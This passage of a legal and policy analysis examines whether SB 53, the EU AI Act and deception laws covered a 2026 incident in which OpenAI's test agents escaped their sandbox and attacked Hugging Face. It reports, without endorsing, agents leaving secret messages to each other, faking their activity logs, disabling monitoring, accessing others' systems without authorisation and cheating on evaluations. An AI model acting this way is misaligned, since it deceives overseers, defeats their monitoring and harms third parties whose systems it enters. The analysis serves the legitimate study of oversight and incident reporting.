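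**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the act again counts this only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 draft, property damage would have been enough, though OpenAI could have disputed whether stolen credentials qualify.

The **deception** part is the only one that doesn't require harm, and the attack comes close to meeting it. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit the deception.

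Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions in the month of the attack. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew then whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that mostly settled this. Pho reports that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

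KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The act excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment.

Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They accepted that a model that can hack on its own is more dangerous, but pointed out that most capability improvements also make a model potentially more dangerous. The attack did limited financial harm and injured nobody, which is far short of mass casualties.

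But SB 53 also counts a model evading its developer's control as a way a catastrophe could happen. Around 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack that nobody had ordered. That is reasonably good evidence that the risk was higher than people had thought. The state's answer was defensible on 10 August, but the investigation published about two weeks later makes it look weaker. The office hasn't publicly changed its position. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

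The same doubt will arise in New York and Illinois, whose laws, according to Arnold and Llerena, define a critical safety incident identically. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, since that bill didn't require deception or injury, though OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of critical harm had not demonstrably increased.

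The state could also have learned of the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains that members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers. Hugging Face could have used that portal, though at first it could only have reported an attack by agents it couldn't identify.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

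The EU AI Act also mainly defines the serious incidents that providers must report by their results. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
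- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack killed nobody. It seems to have caused no irreversible disruption, because Hugging Face contained it, so it doesn't matter here whether a website that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

Fundamental rights are a closer call, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as one of them. In July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. Hardwareluxx later reported that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the definition covers only significant interference with rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Access to a limited set of internal datasets would probably not qualify.

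For harm to property, the draft guidance considers how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials, so harm to property would also be hard to establish. But the Commission wrote the guidance for high-risk systems and might treat general-purpose models differently.

On a strict reading, the attack probably wasn't a serious incident unless it did more damage than anyone has disclosed. Mondaq's analysis left the question open because the answer depended on facts still under investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

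It is easier to conclude that OpenAI had to report under the code of practice. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists reporting cyber incidents among the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic made when they signed the code. OpenAI seems to have reported well within the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. On 31 July Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

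But the code can't add to the act's duties for companies that haven't signed it. Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon after OpenAI did, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Since Meta refused to sign the code, it could argue that the act required a report only if the breakout had one of the four results.

OpenAI's other incidents show how much is left to the company's judgement. In May its agents hijacked a German wiki, though this became public only in September. OpenAI filed a formal report with the EU, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That same month, its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI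 had filed no formal report on this, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

A company that is unsure whether it must report can do so with little legal risk. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models and says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That makes reporting safer for a company that wants to cooperate, but does little to make a reluctant company report.

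### Does the AI Act apply to models in testing?

Even if the attack was serious enough, the AI Act may not have applied to it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. The evaluation was internal, and Article 55's duties apply to providers of models already on the market.

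The Commission disagrees, but has explained its position in different ways. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and mitigate risk run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October that it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

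A Commission official who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster Euronews was more cautious. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and says the condition was met in this case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which prompted a wider discussion of the exemption, noted that the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU.

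The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, also say that the current rules don't cover testing, which they regard as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

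The disagreement is about whether an accident can count as putting a product on the market, which is normally a business decision. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the AI Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. If a car maker's prototype rolled off the test track and hit a pedestrian, the maker might well be liable for the injury, but it wouldn't have started selling the car. On Scannell's view, the agents were in the same position as the prototype.

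The Commission has some good arguments against this. One is that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes. OpenAI never intended such a test, but its agents ended up operating on another company's live systems. The Commission could also point out that one of the models seems to have been released already, since KQED reports that OpenAI blamed both GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that it hadn't yet released. But OpenAI says the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, so this argument might cover only a small part of what happened.

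If the next escape involves only an unreleased model and does no visible damage in Europe, most of these arguments will no longer hold. A company could say that the act didn't apply, and the Commission couldn't point to any effect on the EU market.

The official's answer is also limited in practice because the Commission would act only after a model had escaped. The threat of enforcement could still make a developer secure its test environment better, if the developer thinks the Commission would win. Gori raises a related difficulty from EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Regulators would have to decide whether to accept a developer's statement that it didn't want the escape, or to examine what it did to prevent one.

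No court has ruled on whether the laws covered the attack. The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the incidents but hasn't found that either company broke the law. The attack came about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Reports that depend on harm or release

California's reporting duty mostly covers physical harm. The EU's applies only when there are serious consequences and, on the stricter reading, only after a model's release. The attack happened during internal testing and did little measurable damage. Accidents of this kind are particularly likely during testing, because developers test their newest models before release and sometimes switch off safeguards to see what the models can do. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified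 ones.

Waiting for harm also defeats much of the purpose of reporting. If an AI model killed more than 50 people, the authorities would hear about it without a report from the developer. Arnold and Llerena make this point, and add that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident shows greater risk.

| Incident | Did SB 53 require a report? | What the EU received |
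|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | OpenAI informed the AI Office |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German wiki, May | No, according to Pho | A formal report |
| OpenAI's models interact with RubyGems, May | Probably not, as nobody has reported an injury | No formal report as of September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems, disclosed in July | No, according to Pho | Anthropic informed the Commission |

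A wider reporting duty would probably have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company published its account. Arnold and Llerena say that a report under existing state laws needs little more than the date and a brief summary, so the state would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's website.

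A California requirement to report any loss of control, with or without injury, would have mattered more for the incidents in May, which OpenAI did not disclose at the time. Pho reports that OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity by its agents that month. Under such a requirement, state officials might have known about it by the middle of June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 gives them no power to order OpenAI to stop testing, but they could have asked questions, and OpenAI would have had to consider how its answers would look if something worse happened.

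The objection to a wide reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports. Models often misbehave in tests, and Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An emergency office that received a report of every attempt would struggle to find the important ones. Developers would also spend time on paperwork, and a badly designed duty could discourage them from looking for problems, because those that looked hardest would have the most to report.

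This is a serious objection to some triggers, but Anthropic's own review suggests that others would produce very few reports. After the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Hardwareluxx. A duty to report such access would have produced three reports, while a duty to report cheating would have produced about 1,400 if the models had cheated in 1% of runs.

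European data protection law already uses a trigger of this kind. According to Mondaq, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours when a security failure exposes personal data, whether or not a human attacker was involved. The duty falls on the victim, so if the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face would have had to report the breach, but OpenAI would have had no equivalent duty under that law. A similar rule for AI developers would require a report when a model gets out of its test environment and into systems the developer has no permission to use. A developer could establish those facts quickly, without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

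Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the remaining burden. A developer could send a short notice first and the details after dealing with the incident, and could report less urgent events periodically. Governments could let companies submit anonymised or combined reports, so that a company wouldn't suffer for finding its own mistakes. Arnold and Llerena would reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures and let officials adjust the list as they learned which events matter. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

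Developers have voluntarily disclosed a good deal to the public, but mostly after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had admitted such failures, and warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. Meta soon disclosed a case of its own, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

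## Who enforces the laws, and what does a violation cost?

The Commission could put those questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Act lets it demand answers and fine companies that refuse. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can go to court. By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appeared to have fined a developer under these laws. Any estimate of how well the laws deter violations therefore has to rely on the maximum fines and a guess at how often the authorities would catch a violation.

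### California's two enforcers

SB 53's penalty section is only two sentences long. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer risks a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

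The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Some summaries still cite the $10 million figure from the July 2025 draft.

The section doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer skips a test that its framework promised and then sells the model for 90 days. A court that counted one violation could impose at most $1 million, while a court that counted each day separately could impose up to $90 million. The first reading seems more natural.

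Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties can't sue over a violation, although employees who suffer retaliation can. So Hugging Face couldn't have sued under SB 53 even if OpenAI had violated it.

Rob Bonta, the attorney general, was still assembling his specialists when the act took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that he told Reuters in February he was building an AI accountability programme. Those specialists also have other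 work, because Bonta's office has been investigating sexual images made with xAI's Grok model and will soon enforce new laws on children's chatbots and AI toys.

The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, can receive incident reports but can't fine anyone. According to the California Legislature's digest of the act, the public can't obtain these reports through a records request. A journalist who learns of an incident therefore can't check whether the developer reported it unless the office or the developer tells them.

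Bonta has sued one frontier developer, but not under SB 53. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community. The lack of an SB 53 claim fits the state's conclusion in August that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

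The case also gives some idea of how much SB 53's reporting duty misses. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial, but the state seems to have learned about them through an ordinary investigation rather than through SB 53 reports. Even that investigation left gaps, since Bonta's office claims OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the office.

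### What the AI Office can do

The table lists the AI Office's four powers over providers of general-purpose models in the order the Commission would normally use them.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
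| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

**Requests for information.** A request must give its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

**Evaluations.** The office can evaluate a model if the information it has received isn't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the office request extensive access, including the model's weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track its evaluators, because a developer could otherwise watch the tests and learn how to pass them.

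Choosing the experts may be harder. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them.

Before ordering any measures, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change. For example, a developer might promise to run its hacking tests on computers without internet access. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

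The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the act intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. According to Christoph, the maximum fine falls from 3% of turnover to 1% or €7.5 million if the violation is ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. According to Mondaq, those lower figures come from a separate article on AI systems, and the 3% maximum applies to model providers. Mondaq is probably right, because the procedural regulation treats fines on model providers as coming from a single provision.

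If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the provider broke the act. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to an emergency brake, though a developer whose model was still in testing could argue that it had not yet violated the act.

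The AI Office has far more power than California's officials, but it may not have enough people to use it. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission added 38 people to the office for enforcement. Christoph calls the unit that handles systemic risk small and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The 38 and the 160 aren't directly comparable, because the office already had staff and some of the new people may work on other rules. The Digital Omnibus also gave the office more systems to supervise.

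The Commission is also setting up secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, it will depend heavily on outside experts and on what the developers tell it.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is better placed to know because his firm represents providers, and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents,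 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Companies could not ignore these documents, although the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline a simple request if it concerns an AI system that the office supervises directly. These requests were about models. The European Commission's *Article 91* makes no such exception for them and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

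The requests required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain how they secure and monitor their models and use outside evaluators. Other companies had to explain their copyright policies and provide the training data summaries they should already have published. Mondaq puts this second group at more than 30 companies, all of which had also stayed out of the office's informal talks. Press reports give the same figure for all recipients, so the total is uncertain.

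The copyright requests went to companies that had apparently missed a clear duty. The office probably learned more about frontier risk from the safety requests, but those are harder to follow up because it has to decide whether a developer's security is good enough, not just whether a document exists.

The Commission had not opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic when some outlets, including Punto Informatico, reported in October that it had. Virkkunen had named the two companies and several Chinese firms as recipients of the earlier requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission sent its new questions about incidents on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

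The Commission asked about the number of incidents, how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That limits what a reporting duty can achieve, since developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

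As of early December 2026, the AI Office doesn't appear to have used its formal powers to evaluate a model, order a measure or fine anyone. In late November Uuk described an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow up requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Virkkunen has said that investigations are possible, but that such requests always come first.

### When does a fine deter?

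The earlier testing example compared the cost of obeying a rule with the average fine for breaking it. By the same comparison, the chance of getting caught must be greater than the cost of obeying divided by the fine to deter a developer concerned only with money.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a single violation of SB 53 and $600 million under the AI Act. The table shows the probability of getting caught at which breaking a rule stops being profitable. The costs in the table are invented, and both columns assume the maximum fine.

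| Cost of obeying the rule | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 to write and publish a document | 20% | 0.03% |
| $10 million for two weeks' delay | Breaking the rule pays even if the state always finds out | 1.7% |
| $1 billion for shelving a model | Breaking the rule pays even if the state always finds out | Breaking the rule pays even if the Commission always finds out |

SB 53's penalty is large enough to make a company publish a framework. Anyone can see that a framework is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, far above the 20% needed. The penalty is much less effective at making companies keep the promises inside the framework. If a developer promises two more weeks of testing and a rival is about to release a similar model, the fine won't outweigh the cost of the delay. The state would also struggle to discover that the developer had cut the tests short.

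The gap is wider for the largest companies. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. That implies revenue of more than €300 billion a year, or $1 million in less than two minutes. A startup with a powerful model and almost no sales could owe €15 million in Europe and nothing in California, where the penalty doesn't apply to it.

These are maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, etailment reports. That is around a tenth of what a fine of 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be. If the AI Office were similarly restrained, the developer in the table would face a fine of about $60 million, and a two-week delay would be worthwhile to the developer only if the Commission had at least a 17% chance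 of catching it. That chance is still plausible for a company that has to send the office its unredacted test results, but less so for one whose records nobody outside sees.

### What the formula leaves out

**Market withdrawal** could cost more than any fine. If the same developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a two-month ban on its main models would cost it over $800 million in revenue, compared with a maximum fine of $600 million. A credible threat of a ban could constrain the developer even if the Commission never imposed one.

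A developer has reasons to doubt that the EU would cut off access to its model, though. European businesses that rely on the model would lose it too, and McNeil notes that the EU depends heavily on American software companies. He also reports that recent EU fines on American firms have annoyed President Trump. The EU probably wouldn't risk a quarrel with Washington over a minor violation, but it might over a model that had attacked hospitals.

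**Court orders** can force a company to change how it works, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. Bonta's suit under general law seeks both. The civil penalties would be small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he named, the total would be $400,000. The greater threat to OpenAI is that the suit also asks a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

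**Reputational damage** is the hardest consequence to estimate. Customers and staff may leave a company that breaks its own safety rules, and a lawsuit or request for information brings bad publicity long before any fine. But OpenAI's defence is that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed similar escapes. A customer who left OpenAI over the attack would find few rivals without similar incidents. Publicity should work better against a developer whose failures are unusual.

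A fine deters less when it comes long after the violation. A developer releasing a model today may care little about a penalty several years later, when the model is obsolete and its profits have funded its successors.

### The Digital Services Act precedent

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long these cases might take. Christoph considers it the closest precedent for the AI Office. The act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, and a frontier developer that releases a model every four months would launch three in that time.

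Christoph argues that the requests still changed behaviour, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but he doesn't name a platform that changed a particular practice, so his argument is weak evidence that requests alone will constrain AI developers.

On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, X, Snapchat and TikTok for information about the risks of generative AI, with deadlines of three to six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *EU Presses Big Tech Companies on AI Threats*. The AI Office's requests are therefore not the Commission's first to technology companies about AI, and companies know that many requests lead to no further action.

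So far the AI Office has kept pace with that precedent. It sent its first requests 22 days after its powers began, and four months isn't an unusual time for a regulator to spend on the answers. But it could be slower from here. Christoph notes that the Digital Services Act team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. That team also judged matters such as deceptive design, which a lawyer can see on a screen, whereas the AI Office would have to show that a developer's tests or safeguards were inadequate.

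The Commission should arguably move faster with AI than it did with platforms. A platform's failings usually persist, so even a slow decision can fix them, but a frontier model may no longer be in use by then. Interim measures and binding commitments could help, since the Commission can use both without finishing a full case.

### Washington against the state laws

The federal government could also weaken California's enforcement. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, aimed to block state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and only Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress gave it, can override (pre-empt) one. The order didn't stop California from applying SB 53, which the state was still using to assess the Hugging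 Face attack in August 2026.

In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had already suggested that it might use its own authority to pre-empt state AI laws. Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Broadband Breakfast and others at a Washington conference that it was "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same.

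Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a developer selling the same model everywhere shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI law, because New York copied much of California's text to avoid conflicting rules. Pre-emption is also easier to accept if Congress replaces the state rules with federal ones, which an order against state laws doesn't do.

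On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Bonta in federal court over a state law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law an unconstitutional regime that destroys trade secrets. The federal government did not bring the suit, and the suit does not challenge SB 53. A similar challenge to SB 53 would probably be harder, because SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish. But a ruling that broadly limited the state's power to force companies to publish information could still threaten SB 53.

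Congress could pre-empt SB 53 outright, but this became less likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. Concerns about AI and data centres were partly responsible for the result, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to regulate large AI models, so a federal law might add duties as well as remove them.

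Uncertainty over pre-emption lowers the expected fine. If a developer thought there was a one in four chance that SB 53 would be pre-empted before the state could collect, an expected penalty of $500,000 would fall to $375,000. That $125,000 difference hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue. Losing the duty to publish would matter more, because the public and other regulators rely on the published documents, and California can enforce that duty more easily than any other in the act.

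## Can developers be held liable for misstating their safety practices?

A published framework is a public statement, and a company that describes its safety practices falsely can break general laws against deception that are much older than SB 53. Suppose a developer writes on its website that staff watch every hacking test while it runs, when nobody watches at night. SB 53 doesn't require overnight monitoring, but customers, investors and officials have read the claim, and laws against deception apply to it as they would to a false claim about a car's brakes.

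Laws against deception regulate only what a developer says about its safety practices, so a developer that falsely claims to have overnight staff could comply by hiring them or by deleting the claim. These laws are also harder to apply to promises than to statements of fact, because a company that breaks a promise hasn't necessarily lied. A court would usually want evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after giving up the practice. SB 53 removes that difficulty for large developers, which violate the act if they fail to follow their own frameworks.

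### SB 53's ban on false statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks that its models pose and how it manages them. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such a statement about how they have implemented their frameworks or whether they have complied with them. A statement is material, in the usual legal sense, if a reasonable person would consider it important.

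The ban exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a chief executive says that her company has run every test in its framework, but one test was never run. If her staff had checked properly and told her that every test had been run, the exception should protect the company. If an engineer had reported the missing test a week earlier and nobody had followed up, she might still have believed what she said, but her belief would be hard to call reasonable. The exception covers only the statement. Skipping the test is a failure to follow the framework, and the act has no good-faith exception for that.

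A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but isn't subject to the civil penalty. The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, so a developer accused of exaggerating the security of its test environment could answer that it was talking about ordinary cybersecurity.

### General laws against deception

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Fraud is much easier to prove under this law than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state has to show that the practice was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Courts usually judge whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. A practice is unlawful if it violates another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle count, perhaps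 even by a smaller developer that SB 53's own penalty doesn't cover.

Companies sometimes argue that their statements about how they run their business are contributions to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. The California Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in *Kasky v. Nike* in 2002. Nike had used press releases and letters to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the court held that these could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A developer's blog post about how it contains its models looks fairly similar.

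Federal law has a comparable rule in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. The commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their choices. Only the commission can sue under this section. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can issue an order and fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating the order.

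To win damages under the main federal securities fraud rule, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it in buying or selling shares, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the agency's charges that, after a fatal crash, the company misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applies when a developer raises money from venture capitalists.

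| Law | Who can sue | What they must show about the statement | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Materially false or misleading on catastrophic risk or the framework | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Likely to deceive the public | Court orders and restitution; prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 per violation |
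| FTC Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something that matters to them | An order, with heavy fines for breaking it |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Materially false or misleading; investors must also prove intent or recklessness, reliance and loss | Damages and fines |

The sums in securities cases can be far larger than the others in the table. If a developer worth $500 billion lost 2% of its value because of news that it had skipped tests it claimed to have run, its shareholders would lose $10 billion. Only those who had bought at the inflated price could claim damages, and they would have to prove that the news about the tests, rather than something else that day, caused the fall.

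### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing its Unfair Competition Law on a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. When he issued the subpoena, his office said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

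The California Attorney General sued in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state hasn't yet identified. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and of letting its agents access other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims public nuisance, arguing that careless testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, IBTimes UK reports.

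**The statements.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public of three things: that it monitored its models robustly, that its test environments were strong enough to stop them breaking out, and that it ran experimental sessions under strict control with constant oversight. He offers several reasons for calling this misleading:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were using other people's resources.
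- By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
- OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- Its agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.

The state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI said in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

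The missed signs are probably the state's best evidence, because a company that constantly oversees its tests should notice agents leaving them. The October disclosure is weaker because it shows that the monitoring could fail, but not that OpenAI knew this when it gave its assurances. The state doesn't need to prove knowledge under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge would consider it when setting penalties. OpenAI's exact words will also matter a lot, since "constant oversight" is much easier to disprove than "appropriate safeguards".

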